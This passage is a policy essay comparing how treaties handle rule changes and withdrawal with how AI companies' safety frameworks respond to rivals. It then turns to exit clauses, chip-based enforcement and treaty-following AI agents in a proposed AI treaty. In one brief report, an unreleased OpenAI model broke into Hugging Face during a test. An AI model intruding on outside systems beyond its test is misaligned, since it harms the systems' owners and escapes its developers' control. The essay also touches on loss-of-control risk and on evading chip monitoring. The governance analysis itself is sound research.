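Adjustment can change how much of a listed chemical the parties may use, but adding a chemical to the list requires an amendment. The parties took eight months to bring forward the end of hydrochlorofluorocarbons, but nearly a decade to reach an agreement on HFCs and bring it into force. An arms treaty with the same rules could quickly change the permitted number of missiles, but would need an amendment to cover a weapon that nobody had foreseen.

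### Consent by silence in shipping

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, uses a procedure called tacit acceptance, in which a party accepts an amendment unless it objects. Governments turned to it in the 1970s after several amendments to the 1960 convention on safety at sea got too few ratifications to enter into force.

MARPOL, the main convention on pollution from ships, puts most of its technical rules in annexes. Two-thirds of the parties voting can adopt a change to an annex. The other parties then have at least ten months to object. The change fails if a third of the parties object, or if the objectors' fleets make up half of the world's merchant tonnage. Otherwise it enters into force six months later for every party that did not object, so the minimum delay is sixteen months. The IMO's environment committee met this timetable with new limits on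 air pollution from ships in the northeast Atlantic. It adopted them at a session that ended on May 1, 2026, and they enter into force on September 1, 2027, according to the IMO's *Marine Environment Protection Committee “back on track” towards consensus* (2026).

The same procedure has not produced rules on ships' greenhouse gas emissions. In April 2025, 63 states supported a draft Net-Zero Framework, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework* (2025). It would have set two levels of emissions targets for ships' fuel and charged ships that missed them. The money would have helped developing countries switch to cleaner shipping. But when states met in October to adopt the framework, they voted 57 to 49 to postpone the decision for a year. Saudi Arabia led the move to adjourn, as Lloyd's List's *IMO to delay Net-Zero Framework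 vote for one year* reports, and the United States had also pressured the framework's supporters.

The supporters also failed in 2026. A working group met in late November but produced no agreed text, according to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (2026). Several delegations argued there that mandatory payments fall outside MARPOL's air-pollution annex. If they are right, the supporters might need a separate treaty, which states would have to ratify individually.

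The full committee then met from November 30 to December 4 and again did not vote. It agreed on a three-page outline that weakens the draft, according to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026). The two levels of targets would start as one and split at a date the outline leaves open. Companies that missed their targets could invest in cleaner shipping and earn a return, instead of paying into the common fund. The rules would enter into force in 2029 at the earliest, two years later than first planned. Talks resume in April 2027.

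Tacit acceptance replaces the wait for ratifications, so it saves time only after states have adopted a change. It also gives opponents a reason to fight hard before the vote, because a change may bind them unless they object, and even if they object, other states can apply it to the objectors' ships in port.

### The treaty on conventional forces in Europe

The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) set equal limits on the tanks, artillery pieces, armored vehicles, combat aircraft and attack helicopters that NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact could keep between the Atlantic and the Urals. Each bloc could have 20,000 tanks, for example. The Warsaw Pact dissolved the next year, and some of its former members joined NATO in 1999, but Russia was still bound by limits designed to balance the two blocs.

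The parties made one useful change. The treaty set additional limits for Europe's northern and southern edges, and Russia, which was fighting in Chechnya, exceeded them when they took effect in November 1995. In May 1996 the parties reduced the area these limits covered and gave Russia three more years to comply. The change entered into force a year later, and Russia stayed in the treaty.

A larger revision, signed by the 30 parties in November 1999, never took effect. This adapted treaty replaced the bloc limits with limits for individual countries, but all 30 parties had to ratify it. Russia did so in 2004. NATO's members refused to ratify until Russia withdrew its troops from Georgia and Moldova, as it had promised when the adapted treaty was signed. Russia did not accept that condition. Meanwhile, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania had joined NATO without being parties to the 1990 treaty,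 which had no provision for new members. The adapted treaty would have let them join, but without it, Russia complained, nothing limited the forces NATO could station in those countries.

Russia suspended the original treaty in December 2007 and left it on November 7, 2023. NATO's members then suspended it too. The adapted treaty would have answered two of Russia's main complaints, so it might have prevented the 2007 suspension, although Russia was also angry about American missile defenses. New limits would have been much less likely to keep Russia in the treaty after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Both sides wanted the adapted treaty when they signed it, but NATO's members withheld ratification as leverage in another dispute and got neither the Russian troop withdrawals nor the treaty.

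### Japan and the whaling commission

Japan's exit from the International Whaling Commission shows what can happen when a party repeatedly fails to change a limit, though it had nothing to do with a gain by an outsider. Under the commission's 1946 treaty, a three-quarters majority of the members voting can change catch limits, and a member that objects in time is exempt from the change. In 1982 the members voted to set commercial catches at zero and to reconsider that limit by 1990.

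Japan and Norway both objected to the International Whaling Commission's ban on commercial whaling. Norway kept its objection and still hunts whales commercially as a member. Japan gave up its objection under American pressure, so the ban applied to it from 1988, though it continued to catch whales under an exception for research.

Japan argued that some whale populations were large enough to hunt, but many other members opposed commercial whaling regardless of population size. In September 2018 Japan proposed restoring some commercial whaling and making it easier to approve catch limits. The members rejected the proposal 41 to 27. Japan announced its withdrawal that December, left on June 30, 2019, and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters the next day.

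The promise to review the ban by 1990 did not help Japan, because it guaranteed only a discussion. The comparison with Norway suggests that an exemption can keep a dissatisfied state in a treaty when its partners will not change the rule. But the other members gained less from Norway's membership than they would have if Norway had stopped whaling.

### Majority votes and vetoes

| Change | Consent needed | Can a party stay and refuse the change? |
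|---|---|---|
| Ozone adjustment | Two-thirds, with a majority in each group of countries | No |
| Ozone amendment | Two-thirds to adopt it, then ratifications | Yes, by not ratifying |
| Change to a MARPOL annex | Two-thirds | Yes, by objecting |
| Change to whaling limits | Three-quarters | Yes, by objecting |
| Adapted CFE treaty | Ratification by all 30 parties | Yes, and one refusal blocks it for everyone |

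A rule that requires every party's consent protects each party from unwelcome changes but makes any change unlikely. If each of 30 parties has an independent 95 percent chance of ratifying an amendment, the chance that all 30 ratify it is about 21 percent. With the same parties, the amendment would almost certainly pass under a two-thirds rule. Vetoes also push an agreement toward the preferences of what Helfer, drawing on the legal scholar Richard Bilder, calls "the most intransigent or risk-averse nations."

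Letting a majority adjust a treaty's terms prevents a single party from vetoing a change, but an outvoted party may withdraw. Suppose a new limit would leave a party 5 units worse off. The party will accept the limit if leaving would make it 8 units worse off, but not if leaving would make it only 3 units worse off. Under a consensus rule, it would have vetoed the change and stayed. In the ozone treaty, an established party can leave on one year's notice. If it gave notice on the day of the vote and the adjustment took effect eight months later, it would have to comply for only about four months.

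Binding majority votes therefore work best in treaties whose members would lose a lot by leaving. The ozone treaty qualifies because of its trade restrictions and its fund. An arms treaty may not, since a government that thinks a new limit endangers the country will care much less about trade or reputation. Letting such a government opt out of the limit may keep it in the treaty, but the other members may then want to leave if its restraint was what they valued most.

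Governments seem to recognize the danger of outvoting a powerful minority. The ozone treaty's parties have adopted every adjustment by consensus. *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (Gao, 2026) reports that the IMO's head, Arsenio Dominguez, gave a similar reason for not holding a vote in December. He said forcing a decision could complicate later work on guidelines and certification, which also needs the members' cooperation.

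The risk of losing a vote can still make a minority more willing to bargain. In shipping, however, the minority could also make threats. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Defers Decarbonization Adoption With More Discussions Set for 2027* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reports that an American official threatened sanctions on ships and cargo from states that backed the framework. A two-thirds rule gives each party one vote, but it cannot stop a powerful state from punishing others for how they vote.

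### Why adjustment cannot bind a holdout

Adjusting the treaty's terms can let the parties respond to a holdout's new technology, but it cannot bind the holdout. The parties can only make staying outside less attractive.

The Montreal Protocol bans trade in listed chemicals with states outside it, unless the parties find that such a state already meets the limits. For each chemical, it treats a party that has not accepted the limits as an outsider. The 22 parties that have not ratified the Kigali Amendment will therefore lose access to most of the HFC trade when that ban begins in 2033. MARPOL's parties apply its rules to all ships that enter their ports, whatever their flag. Ships from a country that objects to a new rule, or never joined, may still have to follow the rule to trade.

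Both methods rely on the holdout needing something from the parties, such as chemicals, customers or ports, so they are much weaker against a state that builds its own weapons for its own use. The parties to an arms limit can raise their own ceilings in response, as the interwar escalator clauses allowed, and this may remove a member's reason to leave. But the holdout keeps its weapons, and each increase gives up some of the restraint the treaty was meant to secure. A treaty with adjustable limits on the computing power used for AI would have the same weakness unless the holdout depended on the parties for chips.

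## Have AI companies tied their safety limits to what rivals do?

No treaty limits how capable an AI model may become. The nearest equivalents are policies that AI companies write for themselves. In each one, a company names the dangerous abilities it will test for, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards it will have in place before it builds or releases a model with those abilities. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with such a policy. A company that follows its policy while a rival takes no precautions is in a position like that of a treaty party facing a holdout, and some companies have reserved the right to relax their policies if that happens.

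### OpenAI's clause of April 2025

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, introduced its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and rewrote it in April 2025. Before the rewrite, OpenAI said it would not release any model that posed more than a "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported that after the rewrite, the company was willing to release a "high risk" model once it had reduced the danger, and would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one.

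The clause is narrower than that summary suggests. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the trigger is a rival developing or releasing a model with high or critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements in that area of risk, on four conditions:

- It has rigorously confirmed what the rival did.
- It judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
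- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its own safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI's chief executive decides, on the advice of an internal safety group, and the board can reverse the decision. Like the naval escalator clauses of the 1930s, this arrangement lets OpenAI respond to an outsider without abandoning its limits altogether, but the company does not have to consult anyone outside it.

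Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95 of every 100 attempts to get help with a weapon, and a rival's stop 40. The last condition would let OpenAI fall to 41, so the condition on overall risk has to be the main limit on how far OpenAI can weaken its safeguards. That condition makes sense for deliberate misuse, because a criminal who can already get help from the rival gains little from a second source. It makes much less sense for loss of control, because a second model that might escape human control adds to the danger from the rival's.

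### What happened to Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began with a stricter promise in 2023. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organization GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if its models reached the next level of capability before adequate safeguards were ready. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* contained an exception that allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed the same threshold without equivalent ones. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the U.S. government to regulate.

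In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the whole arrangement. It explained in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose latest version took effect on July 8, that it faced a collective action problem. If one company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace," and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separated what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It plans, for example, to keep its existing protections against weapons misuse and to log all critical AI development. It recommends that every developer of the most powerful models show that even top-tier states could not steal or misuse them to cause a catastrophe, but does not promise to meet that standard alone.

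An appendix to the policy sets out what Anthropic will do in certain competitive situations. Most of it concerns "highly capable" models. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if it is part of a doubling in the pace of AI progress that automation plausibly helped to cause.

| What Anthropic knows about its rivals | What it has promised |
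|---|---|
| Clear evidence that none will soon have a highly capable model | To delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that all those with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can |
| Strong evidence that one has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
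| A careless rival is close, or the evidence is unclear | No specific promise to delay, though it would "strongly consider" pausing |

OpenAI must keep its safeguards until it has confirmed that a rival lacks them. But Anthropic may continue when it is unsure about its rivals, because it must delay only if it has good evidence that they are far behind or careful. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

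Anthropic has accepted more demanding disclosure rules. If it considers the risk from the industry's models high but goes ahead partly because its own models add little to that risk, it must publish a comparison with its competitors, the benefits of continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument that its models add little risk plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board, must explicitly approve the decision.

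Google DeepMind made a broader but much less detailed reservation. In the February 2025 version of its framework, it described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that its own adoption of the framework might depend on whether other companies adopted similar measures. It gave no test for judging those companies' measures and set no minimum for its own safeguards. The current version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on April 17, 2026, raised the security standard for misuse risks, but *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticizes it for its thin section on governance and its reliance on internal judgment.

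### Has any company used such a clause?

No company appears to have announced that it lowered a safeguard under one of these clauses. OpenAI would have to acknowledge lowering one. Anthropic wrote in its July 2026 policy that the situation it feared, in which a careful company pauses and careless ones go on, "has not yet arisen."

Competition has had more influence on the wording of the policies. Anthropic gave it as the reason for its February 2026 rewrite. OpenAI's April 2025 clause is explicitly about rivals, and *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) linked it to growing commercial pressure to release models quickly. The companies explained other changes differently. In May 2025 Anthropic stopped requiring one of its security standards to protect against sophisticated insiders, saying the dangers in question did not warrant it. In July 2026 it revised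 its threshold for automated research because the old wording was hard to apply. These explanations may be sincere, but a company under commercial pressure would have reason to prefer a technical explanation.

OpenAI announced another rewrite of its safety rules in August 2026, for reasons that had little to do with rivals. One of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during a test. OpenAI also had signs that Astra, a model it was preparing for release, had reached the company's critical level for cyberattacks. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), the company paused about two weeks of training, put its largest training run on hold and required new monitoring that adds roughly 20 percent to computing needs. OpenAI was still using its April 2025 framework in September, when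 it confirmed Astra's critical rating in *Path to Astra*.

Anthropic's commitments came closer to applying in November. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reported that on November 10 the company disclosed that it had met its threshold for automated research. Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models, and did not consider its newest released model to have met the threshold. METR, an independent evaluator with access to private data, had found it plausible in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's models crossed the threshold by July. METR calculated from Anthropic's figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just short of the doubling that the policy requires. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold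 by July.

Anthropic would probably not have been obliged to delay, even with a highly capable model on the way. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), had written in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September that, across the industry, AI was starting to help build its successors and safety incidents had happened. If so, Anthropic could hardly have had clear evidence that its rivals were far behind, or strong evidence that they were all careful.

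Anthropic nonetheless put off pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model until at least January, Lotz (2026) reported on November 30 in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. The company will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones, and may lengthen the wait over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

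### Does restraint by one company help?

The companies mainly defend rival-dependent limits by arguing that one company's restraint may only let a less careful one take the lead. The 14-day wait shows how this could happen. If a company produces a new model every 60 days and each model does essential work on the next, the wait stretches the cycle to 74 days. The company then completes about five generations a year, while a rival that does not wait completes six. This example exaggerates the loss, since other work can continue during the wait, but a longer wait would give the rival a larger advantage.

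OpenAI makes the same argument for shared standards, saying that its own pause put it at a competitive disadvantage (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026). The pauses still weaken the defense somewhat, because both companies held back without waiting for rivals to do so. But both pauses were brief and followed alarming events, and both companies were among the leaders. A company that was behind, or that faced a year's delay, might choose differently.

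Anthropic's other main argument is in tension with this defense. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "Race to the Top," in which good safety practices attract talented staff and rivals copy them to compete. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and reports that those companies then become much more interested in that practice. If that effect is strong, a company loses less by being careful alone than the February 2026 rewrite assumes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that a company racing to the front to set an example also makes its rivals race. Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the field, and that a company can set an example without leading, though less powerfully.

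Critics also object to letting each company judge the others. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should regulate itself at all, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public while Amodei was calling for a slower pace.

If companies can loosen their safety limits in response to rivals, and each judges for itself when that is justified, they could all do so at once. Suppose a careless newcomer creates a 10 percent chance of disaster, and three established companies would each add one percentage point by loosening their limits. Each can reasonably call its own contribution small, but together they raise the risk to 13 percent, and the next company to loosen its limits will compare its contribution with that higher figure.

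A mistake could have a similar effect. Suppose two companies both have safeguards of strength 10, and the first wrongly concludes that the second has fallen to 6. Under a clause like OpenAI's, the first could drop to 7, and the second could respond by dropping to 8. Both would then have weaker safeguards, although neither was careless to begin with. OpenAI's duty to confirm the facts makes this less likely, but the companies keep many details of their safeguards secret. A vague standard also makes it harder for outsiders to notice a decline. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes the 2025 text for not specifying how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work, and concludes that it therefore "isn't much of a commitment."

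### Promises without a partner

Unlike a treaty, an AI company's policy commits only the company. Anthropic's promise to match careful rivals resembles a matching obligation between states, but no rival has promised Anthropic anything in return or has a right to enforce its promise.

The policies also have no notice period. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The company must publish a new version on or before the day it takes effect, so its rivals and the public may get no warning. It has issued nine versions since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. A company that can change its policy this easily has little need for an escape clause. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, its policy already had an exception for careless rivals, but the company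 rewrote the policy without announcing that the exception applied.

California law adds some constraint by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain any material change within 30 days, but they can still make the change. OpenAI and Anthropic both meet such requirements with separate documents. OpenAI published its document, the Frontier Governance Framework, in May 2026, and OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as including practices that go beyond the law.

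Outside scrutiny could make the voluntary promises more dependable. Anthropic has committed to give independent evaluators the same kind of ongoing access employees have, and it must share unredacted risk reports with at least 200 of its staff. The evaluators and staff might notice if the company quietly lowered a safeguard, but they could not stop it from changing the policy openly.

The companies now say they want common rules. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, proposes shared safety standards but leaves open the exact threshold at which developers would have to prove their safeguards. Amodei warned in September that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.

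Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that Anthropic has also suggested a worldwide mechanism for slowing or pausing AI, loosely modeled on intermediate-range missile agreements. All the leading developers would have to take part and be able to show credibly that they were complying. The INF Treaty eventually met neither condition, because China was outside it and Russia was cheating.

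## What exit terms could hold in a treaty limiting AI?

A government that had accepted a limit on AI would have little time to respond if an outsider began to catch up. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts the best American models about seven months ahead of the best Chinese ones. Finke also cites figures from the research group Epoch AI showing that the fastest construction so far of a data center for training such models took about 4 months, and that the shortest schedule for a gigawatt-scale site is 12 months.

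AI progress also seems to be speeding up. METR calculates from Anthropic's figures that the pace has nearly doubled. If so, a state serving a year's notice could miss almost as much progress as it once would have in two years.

The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI offers little guidance. Any party can leave on about three months' notice without giving a reason, and the convention binds nobody until five signatories, including at least three Council members, have ratified it. But it covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and does not limit how powerful a model may be, so a state would gain no head start by leaving.

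### Two proposals for leaving

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. The treaty would ban training any model with more than 10²⁴ computing operations and require supervision of runs above 10²². That ceiling is low, since developers had already trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ operations by 2025, according to MIRI's *Summary*. The United States and China would govern the treaty together, each with a veto, and other countries would join later.

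Finke assumes a similar cap, signed by China and the members of NATO, while some less capable states stay out.

| | Scher and colleagues | Finke |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Unlimited | Five years, with a possible extension of two |
| Ground for leaving | Extraordinary events have jeopardized the party's supreme interests | Extraordinary events |
| Notice period | 12 months | 4 months |
| Duty before leaving | Hand over or disable all large chip clusters and chip-making equipment | None |
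| Treatment after leaving | Parties may still use sanctions, cyberattacks or force to stop dangerous AI work | Not specified |
| Changing the limit | The head of a technical body can change it at once for 30 days, after which the United States and China must both approve | A new organization proposes conditions for raising it, and the parties must agree to them |

The main disagreement is over what to do about a capable outsider. Finke would let parties leave to compete with it. Scher and colleagues want the parties to stop it, first by denying it chips, then with sanctions, and as a last resort with cyber or military attacks.

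If no outsider could realistically build frontier AI, Finke would omit the right to withdraw, partly because the Washington naval treaty was relatively successful. That treaty is a weak precedent, because it had an exit clause, which Japan used. A state that was no threat when an AI treaty began could also become one later. Negotiators who wanted to prevent hasty exits could instead bar members from giving notice of withdrawal for the first year or two, as the Paris Agreement does for three years.

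If the treaty has no exit clause, a party might plead a fundamental change of circumstances under Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Finke thinks this plea is likely if an outsider has a realistic chance of overtaking the parties. But the change must be unforeseen, and negotiators would certainly have discussed such an outsider.

A fixed term creates a different problem because, unlike unlimited duration, it gives developers an expiry date to prepare for. Finke warns that developers who expect the parties not to renew the treaty could spend its last months preparing to race. Under this proposal, the limits lapse after five years unless the parties agree on an extension or on conditions for relaxing them, so any party that wants to end the limits can withhold its agreement.

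### How much notice is safe?

Finke bases a four-month notice period on a scenario in which an outsider that has been far behind acquires enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and starts building a data center. If the outsider matches the fastest construction so far, it finishes in four months, so a party that gave notice when construction began would be free to leave the treaty when the data center was finished. Four months is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of notice periods in the 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau studied.

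This calculation leaves out the time that a party needs to recover after the notice period ends. While the limit was in force, its researchers may have moved to other work and its companies may have put off building data centers. A party falls behind if

notice period + rebuilding time > outsider's time to parity

Suppose that rebuilding takes 6 months and that the party gives notice as soon as it sees the danger.

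| Outsider reaches parity in | With 4 months' notice (ready after 10) | With 12 months' notice (ready after 18) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3 months late | 11 months late |
| 12 months | 2 months to spare | 6 months late |
| 24 months | 14 months to spare | 6 months to spare |

The top row is roughly the position of the United States if it stopped and China did not. Neither notice period would protect it, and even an immediate exit would leave it only a month to spare. The bottom row is closer to a treaty that includes both. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States and China both stopped, the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. Twelve months' notice would then be safe. An entry rule requiring both countries to ratify would therefore protect the parties more than cutting the notice period by eight months.

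The parties could also shorten the delay by letting a departing state rebuild while its notice runs. It would then be ready after 6 months with the short notice and 12 with the long one, instead of 10 and 18. But its partners might see the construction as the start of a race. A compromise would let the state put up buildings and power lines but keep its chips under supervision until the notice ends.

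Rebuilding time also depends on what the treaty makes the parties give up. Scher and colleagues would leave existing chips in use under supervision, and acknowledge that a state could then break out quickly. If the parties decommissioned their chips and chip factories instead, a state might need a decade or more to rebuild them. The other parties would have plenty of time to stop a cheater, but a party threatened by an outsider could not catch up even if it left without notice.

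### Why long notice can bring early departures

Long notice works much better against a race among the parties. Suppose two partners give notice of withdrawal at about the same time, and both may rebuild during the notice period. One needs 3 months to rebuild and the other needs 9. With 4 months' notice, the faster partner is bound by the treaty until month 4 but still has a five-month head start. With 12 months' notice, both finish rebuilding before the treaty stops binding them, so the faster one gains no advantage.

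A long notice period forces a party that fears an outsider to decide on weaker evidence. Suppose the party needs 6 months to rebuild its AI capabilities. To be ready when the outsider reaches parity, it must give notice 18 months ahead if the notice period is 12 months, but only 10 months ahead if it is 4 months. Suppose also that warnings of a breakthrough are right one time in four at 18 months and three times in four at 10 months. If the party would lose 10 units by being caught unprepared and 2 by leaving, it gives notice whenever the chance of a breakthrough is above 20 percent. Three in four withdrawal notices would then be false alarms under the long notice period, compared with one in four under the short one, because the party could wait for better evidence.

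Each false alarm could make the remaining parties start preparing too. The departing state can limit the damage by revoking its notice when the threat fades, as the law of treaties allows. But if revoking is easy, a nervous party might keep a notice pending at all times, or pause one and resume it later, as North Korea did. An AI treaty could prevent this by requiring a party that revokes or pauses its notice to restart the full notice period if it later decides to leave.

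Negotiators could set two notice periods for withdrawal, since long notice suits rivalry between members and short notice suits a threat from outside. The normal period could be twelve months, falling to four or less once the treaty's technical body confirmed that an outsider had trained a model above the limit or was building the means to do so. Neither proposal contains such a rule, and it would depend heavily on who confirms the threat. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China can each veto the technical body's decisions, so whichever of them felt safe could block the finding and hold the other to twelve months' notice. It would be better for a finding to stand unless both countries rejected it.

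The evidence might also be incomplete, as it was in 1938, when three governments suspected Japan of building oversized battleships. The parties could agree in advance to treat such a suspicion as confirmed if the outsider refuses to admit inspectors. This would sometimes shorten the notice period when the outsider was merely secretive, but a party could still decide to stay in the treaty.

Raising the limit for everyone might make departures unnecessary. The same draft lets the head of the technical body change the limit immediately if waiting would be a security risk. That power seems meant mainly for tightening the limit, but its wording would also allow an increase to keep up with an outsider. The change lapses after 30 days unless both governments approve it. A temporary increase could have permanent effects, because a party that trained a stronger model during those 30 days would keep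 it unless the treaty required its deletion.

The United States and China could permanently amend the treaty for everyone by agreeing between themselves, which is a problem for smaller parties. Under the ordinary rules, a state that disliked an amendment could decline to ratify it, but here it would have to accept the change or leave on severe terms.

### Giving up the chips before leaving

Scher and colleagues want to prevent a state from gaining the ability to build superintelligence by leaving the treaty. During its twelve months' notice, the state would have to hand over every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or make it permanently unusable. A cluster of 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The state would also lose its equipment for making advanced chips. After it left, the remaining parties could still attack its facilities if they had credible evidence that it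 was trying to build superintelligence.

If a departing state really did all this, its partners would have little reason to leave too. Its power would not jump when it left, and under Powell's condition such jumps break bargains. This would protect strongly against a party that wanted to leave in order to race.

If a party feared an outsider, it would gain nothing by leaving on these terms, because it would give up its own chips while the outsider kept building. Its safety would depend on whether the parties could stop the outsider. They might be able to stop a small state that had to import its chips, but they would have much more trouble with a nuclear-armed state that made its own, since an attack could start the kind of war the treaty was supposed to prevent.

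It is also unclear who would make a powerful state surrender its chips. If China gave notice, it would remain on the two-member governing council for another year, and the draft's articles on the council and withdrawal do not suspend a departing member's veto. China could therefore block any proposal about where its chips should go. The United States could act alone under the article on force, but the threat of force might persuade China to leave without notice. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear program after the country left the NPT.

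Governments might refuse to join on these terms. In the earlier example of exit as insurance, a state joined only if it would lose less than 9 by leaving. A country that had to shut down most of its AI industry would lose far more than it would by leaving an ordinary arms treaty. The clause would make sense only to governments that already believed superintelligence would probably kill their own people, and so could hardly imagine wanting to leave. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that when they wrote the draft, governments were not that worried.

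Washington and Beijing could also make leaving harder by installing switches that let each permanently shut off the other's clusters, or by placing important data centers in third countries that could seize or destroy them. Mutual switches would deter an open departure, but they could also help a surprise attack. A state with a secret stock of unrestricted chips could turn off its rival's clusters and continue developing AI alone.

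### Promises that partners can check, and limits they cannot remove

In *Part III* of a series on hardware-enabled guarantees, Aarne and Petrie (2025) examine a less drastic way to reduce the advantage of leaving first. Their system would seal each AI chip in a tamper-resistant case with a second processor that monitors the chip's work. The processor could just produce reports that other states can check, which would leave each government free to break its promise openly. Or it could block forbidden work, under rules that no government could change alone.

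Their model compares staying in an agreement, which it values at 1, with leaving first and restarting the race. A party leaves if

*U* × (1 − *p*) × *w* > 1

Here *U* is the value of winning the race, *p* is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and *w* is the chance that the first state to leave wins. If *U* is 1.5 and *p* is 10 percent, a state stays in the treaty unless *w* is above 74 percent. If *U* is 2, that threshold falls to 56 percent.

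The model has two players and no outsider, but suppose a holdout's progress reduces the value of staying from 1 to 0.7 and changes nothing else. With *U* at 1.5, a party would then leave if it had more than a 52 percent chance of winning. An agreement that could have survived a large first-mover advantage would break down over a very small one. The model also assumes that losing the race is as bad as a catastrophe for everyone, which Aarne and Petrie consider unrealistic. If losing is less bad than that, leaving is more tempting than these figures imply.

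When states' promises are verified, the first to leave gains little advantage because its partner can see what is happening and respond at once. But both sides still have all their chips, so if the treaty collapsed, a race could begin within days. Limits built into the chips prevent this, because a state that wanted to leave would have to manufacture unrestricted chips, which would give the others time to react.

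One state might secretly find a way around limits built into chips, then race ahead while its rivals' chips remained restricted. Testing would not rule this out. If inspectors examined one in every thousand finished chips, a batch containing 1,000 sabotaged chips would have about a 37 percent chance of passing. Aarne and Petrie think fear of such a one-sided failure could make built-in limits unacceptable to many important states, and they expect verified promises to be more stable in most cases.

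They make an exception for the case where a state could win a decisive advantage before anyone could respond. If checking were nearly continuous, the state might have to do so within hours, which they did not find very plausible in April 2025. Quicker progress since then makes the exception harder to dismiss, although building better models faster is still very different from overpowering a rival overnight.

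The possibility of an outsider gaining ground gives parties another reason to prefer checked promises to rules built into chips. If every major government must approve a change to the built-in rules, a government that does not feel threatened by the outsider can prevent the others from responding. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each set of rules could expire after, for example, three months unless governments renewed it. But in their design, a chip whose rules have expired shuts down or falls back on stricter ones, so a threatened party could not free itself by refusing to renew. If the restrictions lapsed instead, every party would in effect have an exit every three months. A treaty might build only its most important prohibitions into the chips and rely on checked promises for the rest.

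### AI agents that refuse to break a treaty

A government planning a sudden exit would want to prepare in secret. People asked to help might refuse or tell the press, but governments may increasingly use AI agents for this work. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, cites experiments in which AI agents carried out dishonest requests much more often than people did. It proposes that governments use agents that follow instructions unless doing so would breach a particular treaty.

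Before acting, such an agent would look for treaty provisions that its plan might violate and work out how they applied. It would check any rulings by the treaty's tribunal, estimate the chance of a breach, and refuse to act if that chance was above an agreed level. A government could then promise not to use its agents for a forbidden project, and it would not have to open all its offices to inspectors.

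The article leaves open how such a treaty should handle withdrawal. Logically, the agents should keep refusing until the notice period ends and then follow their government's orders. But they would need to know whether the withdrawal was valid. If North Korea had used such agents in January 2003, they would have had to decide whether one day's notice was enough. The agents could simply treat the treaty as binding until its secretariat confirmed the departure date. A government could still switch to other agents, but it would have to replace much of its workforce first, and its partners might notice.

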